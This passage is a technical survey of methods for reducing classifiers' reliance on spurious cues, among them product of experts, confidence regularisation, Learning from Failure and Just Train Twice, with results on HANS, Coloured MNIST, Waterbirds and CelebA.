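Some of their gain on HANS doesn't depend on describing the right cue. A bias-only model that read only the hypothesis can't detect overlap, but using it raised BERT's F1 on reordered words to 79.8, more than the overlap features did. It lowered the MultiNLI score by only 0.2 points, though it helped less on the other types of pair.

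### Avoiding the loss

He et al. expected some loss of accuracy on the ordinary test set, because the method no longer optimises for data like the training set and learns little from the examples it gives less weight. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, traced most of the loss to those examples. Putting the bias-only model back into the product at test time restored BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI but brought back the poor results on HANS. Part of the loss may therefore be unavoidable, since the MultiNLI test data contain the same cue and a model that doesn't use it will miss some correct answers.

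Their alternative, confidence regularisation, keeps every example at full weight but makes its target less certain. First, a teacher model with the same architecture as the main model trains normally and gives a probability t_j to each label j. The method then softens these probabilities:

new target for label j = t_j^(1−b) / Σ_k t_k^(1−b)

Suppose the teacher gives the true label 96% and each of the other two labels 2%. If b is 0.9, the new targets are about 42%, 29% and 29%. If b is 0.1, they are about 94%, 3% and 3%. The main model trains on these targets, so it still learns the right answer on a bias-aligned example but is not trained to be confident in it.

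This raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1% and left MultiNLI unchanged at 84.3%. In the same comparison, the product gained about as much on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the MultiNLI test set. Copying the teacher without softening, which requires no knowledge of the cue, already raised HANS accuracy to 64.4%.

The method worked less well on Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same. Overlap features alone solve almost 80% of its training examples, and the bias-only model gives the true label more than 80% probability on 53% of them, compared with 12% in MultiNLI. Most of the softened targets were therefore close to uniform. Accuracy on duplicate questions fell from 88.4% to 85.0%, while accuracy on adversarial non-duplicates rose only from 9.8% to 19.8%. The product reached 49.9% on the adversarial non-duplicates, but its accuracy on duplicates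 fell further. Confidence regularisation avoids the trade-off only when the training data contain enough examples that the cue doesn't solve.

### Replacing the description with a weak model

All these methods require someone to find the cue first. Later in 2020, the same group tried to remove that step in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020). They fine-tuned a copy of BERT on 2,000 MultiNLI examples for three epochs and used it as the bias-only model for the remaining examples. In a test with an artificial cue, BERT learned the cue first. Early in training, it reached 100% accuracy on examples that fitted the cue and nearly 0% on those that broke it.

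Reweighting with the briefly trained model brought accuracy on HANS to 68.6%, close to the 69.2% reached with overlap features. Using the briefly trained model in the product lowered MultiNLI accuracy by 2.2 points more than using the known cue did, probably because it reduced the influence of more of the training data. Gradually flattening its predictions during training recovered 1.2 of those points. On four other inference datasets, models debiased with the briefly trained model and confidence regularisation did slightly better than standard BERT, while models debiased only against overlap did worse on two of the four.

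Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, limited the size of the weak model instead of its training data. Their weak model, TinyBERT, has 4 million parameters, while the main model has 110 million. It scored 67% on MultiNLI, 99.8% on entailed HANS pairs and 0.4% on non-entailed ones, so it relied almost entirely on overlap. Its errors reflected two cues that nobody had specified in advance. Of 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence, 43% had a negation in the hypothesis and a wrong "contradiction" prediction, and another 43% had high overlap and a wrong "entailment" prediction.

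The table shows Sanh and colleagues' comparison of product models, all with BERT as the main model.

| Training | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| Product, overlap features (Clark and colleagues) | 83.0% | 64.7% | 71.2% |
| Product, BERT trained on 2,000 examples (Utama and colleagues) | 80.7% | 86.1% | 55.2% |
| Product, TinyBERT | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
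| Product, TinyBERT, plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

The four product models score about 68% to 71% when averaged over the two halves of HANS, compared with 62% for standard training. They differ more in how often they predict "entailment" than in how well they distinguish the two kinds of pair.

Both methods depend on keeping the first model weak. When Sanh and colleagues used a first model with 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on non-entailed HANS pairs but 3% on entailed ones and 28% on MultiNLI. At that size, the first model solved so much of the task that learning from its remaining mistakes led the main model to do roughly the opposite. Utama and colleagues chose their settings so that the first model got 60–70% of unseen training examples right, usually with high confidence. This choice requires no HANS data, but it still relies on the assumption that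 a model with that accuracy is using a bias. *Learning from Failure* makes a similar assumption with images.

### Wasted examples and remaining cues

A bias-only model shows that a cue is enough to label an example, but the main model may have used better evidence. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this by deleting one word at a time and recording how much each model's score for the true label changed. They counted an example as handled differently if the two models depended on clearly different words. This measure agreed closely with two human annotators on 1,000 examples.

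On MultiNLI, a normally trained BERT model and a hypothesis-only model both classified 5,381 validation examples correctly, but they handled 32% of these differently. The share was the same with TinyBERT as the biased model. In one example, the hypothesis-only model relied mainly on "never", while the normally trained model also used "worked" in the premise and the phrase "never worked". Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that giving all such examples less weight wastes training data. They acknowledge that the normally trained model may have used a different bias, and their experiments don't measure how much accuracy the lost examples would restore. Differences were more common when the premise entailed the hypothesis, so they suggest making the weights depend on the label too.

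A separate objection is that a model can stop following a cue in its answers and still represent it internally. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict from BERT's internal features whether every hypothesis word appeared in the premise. They measured how much those features shortened the code needed to transmit these yes-or-no labels. A higher compression ratio means the cue is easier to extract.

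The ratio was 1.9 for BERT before fine-tuning and 3.2 after standard training on MultiNLI. It rose to 4.8 after a form of reweighting with TinyBERT as the weak model, while accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs with reordered words rose from 38.9% to 75.3%. The cue was generally easier to extract from the debiased models, though the relation was not strict, possibly because a model has to detect overlap to treat overlapping pairs differently.

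How much this matters depends on the aim. He and colleagues wanted to change how the cue affects the label, not to remove it from the features, because words such as "not" carry meaning that the task requires. Better accuracy on HANS is the relevant result for that aim. A cue that remains easy to extract could still cause problems if somebody later retrains the last layer on biased data.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

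BERT still fails in the same way when researchers repeat the original experiment. In *UNMASK* (2026), standard training reached 84.6% accuracy on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the non-entailed HANS pairs with reordered words. A product of experts built on automatically discovered cues raised accuracy on those HANS pairs to 54.3% and lowered MultiNLI accuracy to 83.7%. The HANS result is unstable, with a standard deviation of 19 points over three runs.

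BERT is small and old by current standards, so its failure is weak evidence about newer language models. Researchers still test larger models on these cues. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) fine-tunes the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on MultiNLI and uses HANS to measure its reliance on overlap. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) uses accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs as its key measure of reliance on shallow heuristics.

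Using language models to write the training data doesn't remove the cues either. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) trained BERT on SNLI hypotheses alone and tested it on pairs written by GPT-4. BERT got 88% right without seeing a premise, compared with 72% on SNLI. The generated data also had a cue that SNLI lacks: a hypothesis containing the capitalised word "There" was usually entailed.

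## Coloured digits: learning from the mistakes of a biased model

Methods that presume a bias without knowing what it is rely on a network learning the misleading cue before it learns the task. In the work on sentence pairs, this meant keeping the first model weak. Nam and colleagues tested the assumption on images, then used it to build a method called Learning from Failure. They keep their first network biased throughout training through its loss function rather than by making it weak.

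### Two datasets with a built-in cue

Coloured MNIST is based on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Nam and colleagues drew ten colours at random and paired each with one digit. A bias-aligned image shows the digit in its paired colour, with a little random variation, while a counter-example shows it in one of the other nine. They made four versions, with 95%, 98%, 99% and 99.5% of the training images aligned, so the most biased version has only 300 counter-examples.

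Corrupted CIFAR-10 applies the same scheme to 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object. The cue is a type of image damage, such as fog, frost or pixelation, and each kind of object usually appears with its own type.

In the unbiased test sets, every combination of label and cue is equally common, so only a tenth of the images are aligned. A network that relied on colour alone would score 10%.

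### Harmful and harmless biases

Nam and colleagues trained networks on data that were 99% aligned, then swapped the task and the cue and trained again. The table compares these networks' accuracy on the unbiased test set with that of networks trained on data without the correlation.

| Task | Cue | Trained without the correlation | Trained on 99% aligned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 96.41% | 50.34% |
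| Colour | Digit | 100.00% | 99.97% |
| Object | Corruption | 80.00% | 22.72% |
| Corruption | Object | 99.62% | 98.34% |

The correlation between digit and colour is equally strong whether a model is trained to predict the digit or the colour, but it does damage only when the model is predicting the digit, because colour is easier to learn. Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if it lowers accuracy on the unbiased test set, and benign if it does not.

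The training loss showed the same difference. With a harmful bias, the loss on aligned images quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on counter-examples rose before it began to fall. With a harmless bias, the two curves were almost indistinguishable.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, give a formula for how much an early-learned cue slows the learning of the real feature. Suppose there are two classes, a share λ of the examples is aligned, and the network gives the answer suggested by the cue a probability of λ. The push on the network's output is 1 minus the probability of the true label, which is 1 − λ for an aligned example and λ for a counter-example. The average push is then

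λ · (1 − λ) + (1 − λ) · λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

The push is 1/2 while the network is still guessing at random, so learning the cue reduces the signal for the real feature to 4λ(1 − λ) times its initial value. This factor is 0.19 when 95% of the examples are aligned and about 0.04 when 99% are.

Whether the network learns the cue first depends on both how strong and how common the cue is. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of a wide network, that the cue is learned first if βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀. Here βₛ and β꜀ are the strengths of the cue and the real feature, and α is the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label. At α = 0.95, this condition holds when the cue is more than about 1.1 times as strong as the real feature.

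### Two networks trained together

Learning from Failure trains a biased network and a debiased network simultaneously on the same images. Only the debiased network makes predictions after training.

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Update the biased network with a loss that favours images it already gets right.
3. Compute the ordinary cross-entropy loss of each image in both networks, and turn the two losses into a weight.
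4. Update the debiased network with its cross-entropy loss multiplied by that weight.

The loss in step 2 is generalised cross-entropy, which Nam and colleagues took from earlier work on wrongly labelled data:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the true label, and q is a number between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the formula becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Nam and colleagues set q to 0.7, as in the earlier work.

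The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. At the start, a network with ten classes gives every label a probability of about 0.1, so the factor is about 0.2 for every image. Suppose the network then learns to rely on colour, so that p rises to 0.9 on an aligned image and falls to 0.02 on a counter-example. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the size of the gradient on the true label's score would be 0.10 for the aligned image and 0.98 for the counter-example, so the network would start to correct its mistakes. Under the generalised loss, the sizes are about 0.09 and 0.06, so the counter-example loses most of its influence and the network keeps relying on colour.

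The weight in step 3 is the relative difficulty of the image:

weight = loss of the biased network / (loss of the biased network + loss of the debiased network)

If the biased network gives the true label a probability of 0.99 and the debiased network gives it 0.6, their losses are 0.01 and 0.51. The weight is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.51), or about 0.02. If the biased network gives the true label of a counter-example a probability of only 0.02, its loss is 3.91. With the debiased network's loss still at 0.51, the weight is 3.91 / (3.91 + 0.51), or about 0.88.

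The 99% version of Coloured MNIST has 59,400 aligned images and 600 counter-examples. If these two weights applied to every image in their respective groups, the counter-examples would carry about 32% of the total weight instead of 1%. In practice, the weights change as both networks learn, and Nam and colleagues smooth the losses over time to keep training stable.

### Results

The table shows accuracy on the unbiased test sets. Unlike the other two methods, Group DRO used the true colour or corruption label of every training image.

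| Dataset | Aligned share | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 95% | 77.63% | 85.39% | 84.50% |
| Coloured MNIST | 98% | 62.29% | 80.48% | 76.30% |
| Coloured MNIST | 99% | 50.34% | 74.01% | 71.33% |
| Coloured MNIST | 99.5% | 35.34% | 63.39% | 59.67% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 45.24% | 59.95% | 53.15% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 17.93% | 31.66% | 29.26% |

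Surprisingly, the method without bias labels did better than the one with them. Part of the reason may be that Group DRO minimises the worst group's loss rather than the average loss. Ten digits and ten colours also make 100 groups, and when 99.5% of images are aligned, each of the 90 counter-example groups has only about three images.

The gains came with lower accuracy on aligned images. Nam and colleagues also report accuracy on the counter-examples alone, so we can combine it with overall accuracy to calculate accuracy on the aligned images, which make up the remaining tenth of the test set. With 95% of training images aligned, accuracy on counter-examples rose from 75.17% to 85.77%, while accuracy on aligned images fell from nearly 100% to about 82%. With 99.5% aligned, accuracy on aligned images fell from 100% to about 62%. On a test set as skewed as the 95% training set, standard training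 would therefore score about 99% and Learning from Failure about 82%.

The weight formula may explain part of this loss. If the debiased network gives the true label of an aligned image a probability of 0.05, while the biased network gives it 0.99, the weight is about 0.003. Training therefore puts almost no weight on correcting the debiased network's mistakes on images that the biased network gets right.

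The method also depends heavily on the generalised loss. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy on the 99% version of Coloured MNIST, the debiased network reached 49.90% accuracy, no better than standard training. The biased network had partly learned the digits as well as the colours, so its mistakes no longer identified the counter-examples. Replacing the weights with RUBi, an earlier rule that uses the biased network to mask the other network's predictions, gave 52.41%.

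On the CelebA hair-colour task, the method raised accuracy on counter-examples from 52.52% to 81.24%, close to Group DRO's 83.40%. Nam and colleagues also built Biased Action Recognition (BAR), a dataset of 2,595 photographs. Its training images show six actions in their typical places, such as climbing on a rock wall, and its test images show the same actions elsewhere. The method raised average accuracy on these test images from 51.85% to 62.98%. Researchers still use it as a baseline, including outside image recognition. *EMO-Debias* (2025), for example, adapts it to gender bias in recognising emotions from speech.

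### What the method has to assume

According to Nam and colleagues, their method requires knowing only whether the dataset has a bias that behaves as they observed, but answering yes means making several assumptions at once.

The data must contain a harmful bias, and the images that are hard for the biased network must be counter-examples to that bias, not images mislabelled or difficult for other reasons.

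The cue must also be easier to learn than the task. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) points out that Learning from Failure fails on Coloured MNIST if colour is the task and the digit is the cue. The biased network still learns colour first, and the example weights then steer the debiased network away from the right answer. The images are the same whichever attribute is the task, so the user has to decide which one counts as the bias.

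Qiu and colleagues argue that this assumption looks safer than it is because popular benchmarks use unusually easy cues. They built harder datasets, including one in which each image joins two photographs. The task is to tell whether one photograph shows a cat or a dog, and the cue is whether the other shows a truck or a car. The cue agrees with the label in 95% of the training examples. With this harder cue, the network learned both features at the same time, and its early mistakes did not clearly mark the counter-examples.

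Qiu and colleagues measured how well two related methods found the counter-examples, using the Jaccard score. This is the number of examples in both the predicted and the true set, divided by the number in either. The best score stayed below 0.5. If the two sets are the same size, a score of 0.5 means that a third of the selected examples are wrong. After upweighting, worst-group accuracy was 53%, close to chance for two classes. A network trained on similar images without the correlation averaged about 85%. They didn't run Learning from Failure itself in this test, but they count it among the methods that depend on an early separation.

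Their results also make it harder to divide biases into harmful and harmless ones. In experiments with artificial features, a cue almost as complex as the real feature still considerably slowed learning of the real feature. A bias can therefore do harm without being learned distinctly earlier, and when it does, the biased network's mistakes are a poor guide to the counter-examples.

Some datasets also contain more than one cue. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) tests its method on a version of MNIST with two background colours, because making a network rely less on one cue may make it rely more on the other.

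### Counter-examples in the biased network's training data

The biased network trains on the whole dataset, including the counter-examples it is supposed to get wrong. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) showed in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* that even a few of these counter-examples considerably harm debiasing. The biased network can't use colour to fit a digit in the wrong colour, so it has to learn something about the shape or memorise the image. In both cases its loss on that image falls, which reduces the image's weight in training the debiased network.

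Lee and colleagues measured the effect by removing images from the biased network's training data while the debiased network kept the full set. They used Coloured MNIST and BFFHQ, a set of face photographs in which most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. The task in BFFHQ is to tell young from old. Counter-examples made up 1% of each dataset. They trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy. The table gives the debiased network's accuracy on unbiased test sets.

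| Aligned images kept | Counter-examples kept | Coloured MNIST | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.48% | 62.10% |
| 100% | 60% | 73.87% | 73.96% |
| 100% | 20% | 81.58% | 79.36% |
| 60% | 20% | 75.75% | 75.88% |
| 20% | 20% | 63.21% | 69.12% |

Their version of Coloured MNIST has 55,000 training images, of which 491 are counter-examples. Removing about 390 of these from the biased network's training data raised the other network's accuracy by 23 points. The last two rows show that discarding aligned images as well undoes much of the gain, because the biased network needs them to learn the cue.

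This experiment used the true bias labels. To avoid needing them, Lee and colleagues developed a filter called BiasEnsemble. They train five networks from different random starting points with the generalised loss, each for 1,000 steps instead of the 50,000 of the main training. Each network marks an image as aligned if it gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.99. The biased network then trains only on images that at least three of the five networks mark as aligned, but it still computes weights for every training image.

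Using several networks helps because a cue such as gender has many visible parts. On the face photographs, one network relied mainly on the lips and another on the eyes and eyebrows. On Coloured MNIST, filtering with one network kept 84% of the aligned images and 4.6% of the counter-examples, while filtering by a vote of five networks kept 99.96% and 1.4%.

The filter raised Learning from Failure's accuracy from 76.81% to 81.17% on Coloured MNIST and from 69.24% to 75.08% on BFFHQ. Training the original method for the same number of extra steps raised accuracy on Coloured MNIST only to 76.96%. Averaging five biased networks without filtering their data lowered accuracy to 66.73%, because all five gradually learned the digits. A stricter filter removed almost all the counter-examples from BFFHQ but also more than 40% of the aligned images, and accuracy reached only 70.00%. All these figures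 are the best test accuracies reached during each run, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

The filter and the method it improves both assume that briefly trained networks learn the cue and little else. The filter worked less well on a version of BAR with only 14 counter-examples, where about half of them remained after filtering and accuracy rose by three points. On BFFHQ with 5% counter-examples, the original method scored 79.80%, below the 82.88% of standard training, while the filtered version reached 85.48%.

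In *Diffusing DeBias*, Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by training the biased network only on generated images. They train a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, on the biased dataset. Nearly all waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset are over water, so the model's generated waterbirds usually are too. The biased network trains on 1,000 generated images per class and then stays fixed. The debiased network trains on the real images, weighted by the same formula as in Learning from Failure.

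This version reached 91.56% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with the 78.00% listed for Learning from Failure. The 91.56% is the best result from several settings of the image generator, and the others gave between 87% and 90%. Training the diffusion model took about 14 hours on the largest dataset (19,200 images).

Finding the counter-examples more accurately has limited benefit. In *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection*, Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues (2024) treated them as outliers among a biased network's features and gave them extra weight. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 99.5% aligned images, this reached 27.26% accuracy, close to the 28.81% they list for Learning from Failure. Using the true bias labels instead of their estimates raised the figure to 35.98%. That is still less than half of the 80% that Nam and colleagues' network achieved without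 the correlation, probably because 250 counter-examples spread over ten classes contain too little variety to learn from.

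## Just Train Twice: no labels in training, but labels for tuning

Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side and needs a special loss to keep the first one biased. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) replaces this with two ordinary training runs, one after the other. The method uses no background or gender labels in training, yet it recovers most of Group DRO's advantage over standard training. However, it needs those labels to choose its settings, and without them the advantage largely disappears.

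### Two training runs

The method, usually shortened to JTT, has four steps.

1. Train a network in the standard way for T epochs, stopping while it still misclassifies some training examples.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies, which Liu and colleagues call the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a new network on this set in the standard way, and use only this network for predictions.

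The last step amounts to minimising

λ · (sum of losses over the error set) + (sum of losses over all other examples)

A network that has trained only briefly, or under a strong penalty on large parameters, tends to have learned the cue without memorising the exceptions, so its mistakes should include many counter-examples. If T is too large, the network fits every training example, the error set is empty and the second run is the same as standard training. If T is too small, the network also gets many ordinary examples wrong. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when T was between 40 and 60 epochs and fell outside that range.

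The best settings vary a lot between datasets. In their search, Liu and colleagues found that 60 epochs and a λ of 100 worked best for Waterbirds, one epoch and a λ of 50 for CelebA, and two epochs and a λ of 6 for two text datasets.

### Results on four datasets

One of the text datasets is MultiNLI, this time with negation in the hypothesis as the cue for contradiction. The other is CivilComments, which contains online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and the cue is the mention of a demographic identity. Its eight identities and two labels give 16 overlapping groups.

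| Dataset | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, JTT | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, standard training | Average, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 95.6% | 88.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 78.6% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 92.6% | 91.1% |

On average, JTT closes 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and Group DRO, though only about half of it on MultiNLI. It beats Learning from Failure on all four datasets, by 2 to 11 points. Average accuracy falls by 4.2 points compared with standard training. The drop is largest on CelebA, where JTT loses 7.6 points and Group DRO only 2.7.

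The near tie on CivilComments is less impressive than it looks. Liu and colleagues point out that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments, without considering which identities they mention, does about as well there as Group DRO.

### Inside the error set

After training, Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to check which groups made up the error set, the examples that the briefly trained network had misclassified. In the table, recall is the share of the worst group that is in the error set, and precision is the share of the error set that belongs to the worst group.

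| Dataset | Worst group | Recall | Precision | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with negation | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments that mention Christians | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% |

Recall is high except on MultiNLI, but precision is low everywhere. On Waterbirds, a recall of 87.5% means the error set contains 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. If those make up 19.1% of the set, it has about 257 images. The rates that Liu and colleagues report for the other groups give its approximate composition.

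| Group | Training images | Images in the error set | Share of the error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 19% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 27% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 53% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 1% |

More than half of the upweighted images are therefore bias-aligned. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of waterbirds, which make up only 23% of the training images, so a briefly trained network tends to predict "landbird". The same pattern appears in CelebA, where only 15% of the people are blond and about three quarters of the error set are blond women, who are also bias-aligned. On CivilComments, toxic comments are about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mention, and non-toxic comments are almost absent. JTT therefore mostly upweights the toxic class, which probably explains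 why plain class balancing works as well on this dataset.

These bias-aligned images are useful. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Besides balancing the classes, these images may help by keeping the background a weak cue to the type of bird. With every image in the error set repeated 100 times, waterbirds make up about 67% of the birds on water and 56% of the birds on land. Without the repeated waterbirds on water, they make up only 13% of the birds on water and still 56% of those on land. The background would again be a useful cue, but water would now predict landbirds.

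The mix of groups in the error set matters much more than the particular images. Swapping every image for a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy only to 86.0%. Replacing the bias-aligned images with random bias-aligned ones, regardless of group, lowered it much more, presumably because most of the replacements were landbirds on land.

Identifying the counter-examples perfectly doesn't help by itself either. Liu and colleagues used the true labels to upweight all the counter-examples and only those, and reached 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT. On CelebA, their definition of a counter-example covers blond men and also dark-haired women, who are the largest group in the dataset. Giving each group its own weight works far better, as the results for balanced groups on Waterbirds showed, but it requires the labels.

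### Keeping the error set fixed

An older method also upweights difficult examples without group labels, but it reselects them at every step. It minimises the average loss over the fraction α of the data with the highest current loss, a quantity called conditional value at risk (CVaR). In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it reached 75.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA, far below JTT.

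Just Train Twice tested whether the constant reselection was the problem by updating JTT's error set during the second run, using the new network's mistakes. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% with an update every 10 epochs and 88.6% with one every 50. Frequent updates probably fail because a group leaves the error set as soon as the network improves on it, and the network can then go back to relying on the cue. The CVaR method was unstable in this way. At some points in training it upweighted only 20% of the waterbirds on land, while JTT's fixed set contained nearly 90% of them.

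### The labels needed for tuning

Besides T and λ, JTT has the usual training settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty on large parameters. Liu and colleagues chose all of these, and the epoch at which to stop, by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They then repeated the search using average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy under both rules.

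| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

All six figures for tuning by average accuracy are below those of standard training in the same study (72.6% and 47.2%), although Liu and colleagues tuned standard training for worst-group accuracy. This may be because tuning by the average rejects the settings that make JTT work. In the earlier table, JTT has an average accuracy of 93.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 97.3% for standard training. Liu and colleagues found that tuning by the average typically led to weaker penalties and longer training, conditions under which loss weights have little effect.

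Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, describe two ways average accuracy misleads the search. An ordinary validation set contains the same cue as the training set, so a model that relies on the cue scores well on both. Choosing the epoch with the best average accuracy can also stop training too early. While a network is unlearning the cue, its accuracy on counter-examples rises, but its accuracy on the far more numerous aligned examples may dip for many epochs.

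They measure the damage with a ratio they call the price of unawareness:

price = best worst-group accuracy among all settings tried / worst-group accuracy of the settings with the best average validation accuracy

The Waterbirds validation set is balanced by background, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues weighted its images to match the training set when they computed average accuracy. Tuned by that average, JTT scored 44.5% on the worst group, no better than the 44.9% of standard training. Using group labels to choose among the same settings would have given about 60%, or 1.36 times as much. For Learning from Failure, choosing with labels would have multiplied worst-group accuracy by 1.32 on Waterbirds and 1.68 on CelebA. JTT still beat standard training by 23 points on a task with coloured digits, so tuning by average accuracy doesn't always erase the benefit.

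In another comparison on CelebA, many methods that infer groups did worse than standard training when they had no validation group labels, according to *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024).

The labelled set can be small. Liu and colleagues cut the validation sets to a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth and tuned JTT again. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy stayed at 81–82%, even with only 993 labelled images. On Waterbirds, it was 86.9% with 119 images but 76.0% with half as many. The smallest Waterbirds set should contain about seven waterbirds on land, so one image changes that group's measured accuracy by about 14 points.

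Annotating 119 images takes little work, so the main difficulty is knowing what to annotate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone must know about the spurious correlation to define the groups. JTT needs labels for a known bias during tuning, even though its training assumes only that some bias exists.

### Stand-in groups for model selection

One way to avoid the labels is to build substitute groups from the predictions of a biased model. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, sort the validation examples by their true label y and by the label b that a biased model predicts. They then score a candidate model f by its average accuracy over the resulting cells:

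score(f) = (1/K²) · Σ over all y and b of Acc(f, S(y, b))

Here K is the number of classes, and S(y, b) is the set, or cell, of validation examples with true label y and biased prediction b. If the biased model relies on the background, the cell of waterbirds it classifies as landbirds will consist mostly of waterbirds on land. For tasks with few classes, Tsirigotis and colleagues recommend using the lowest cell accuracy instead of the average.

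Suppose a validation set contains 1,000 birds, half of each kind, and 50 of them are counter-examples. Model A gets 99% of the aligned images and 60% of the counter-examples right, while model B gets 94% and 88%. Average accuracy is about 97% for A and 94% for B, so a developer selecting by average accuracy would choose A. If the biased model classifies by background alone, the four cells are the true groups, and averaging accuracy equally over them gives 79.5% for A and 91% for B.

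The criterion fails if the biased model is too accurate. If it classified all 1,000 birds correctly, the two cells with counter-examples would be empty, and the score would again favour A. To prevent this, Tsirigotis and colleagues keep their biased model weak, usually by training a network on the images without labels, freezing it, and fitting only a linear classifier on its features. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% counter-examples, the correlation between the validation score and test accuracy was 0.82 with this biased model and 0.69 with one trained end to end on labels.

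Tsirigotis and colleagues used no group labels at any stage and reached 86.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, though the CelebA results varied considerably between runs. JTT needed group labels to reach 86.7% and 81.1%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the criterion, because Tsirigotis and colleagues also changed the training method. They correct the network's outputs using the biased model's predictions, much as a product of experts does.

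Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea on JTT in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access*. They trained several standard models and used each one to split every class of the validation set into the images it got right and those it got wrong. To choose a split without group labels, they averaged the pixels of the images on each side and kept the split whose two average images differed most. On CelebA, men made up 65% of the blond people in the "wrong" set and 4% of those in the "right" set.

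Imperfect groups can still rank models correctly. Suppose a share α of one stand-in group and a share β of the other really belong on the opposite side, and that chance alone decides which examples these are. The measured gap between the groups, such as the difference in how often the model recognises blond hair, is then

measured gap = (1 − α − β) · true gap

For the blond people above, α is 0.04 and β is 0.35, so the measured gap is 61% of the true one. Every candidate's gap shrinks by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. Veldanda and colleagues concede that a real model's mistakes are not random in this way. The formula also applies only to gaps between groups, not to worst-group accuracy.

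On CelebA, JTT reached 68.1% accuracy on the worst group when tuned with the stand-in groups, compared with 78.6% with the true gender labels and 38.7% for standard training. Tuning with the stand-in groups thus kept about three quarters of the gain over standard training. Both JTT figures are the best of five searches, each restricted to a different band of average accuracy. In the other bands, the stand-in version scored between 59% and 63%. A method that retrains only the last layer lost much less, scoring 81% with stand-in groups and 82% with true ones, perhaps because it has fewer settings to get wrong.

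Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) run a cleaner test in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, comparing inferred and true groups with the same training method. They retrain the last layer on equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss images from each class. To choose the settings, they use an existing algorithm to split each class into two parts, so that the link between the model's output and the label differs as much as possible from one part to the other. They keep the settings that give the best accuracy on the worst-performing part.

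| Selection by | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred parts | 88.4% | 85.3% | 82.1% |
| True groups | 89.4% | 84.6% | 83.5% |

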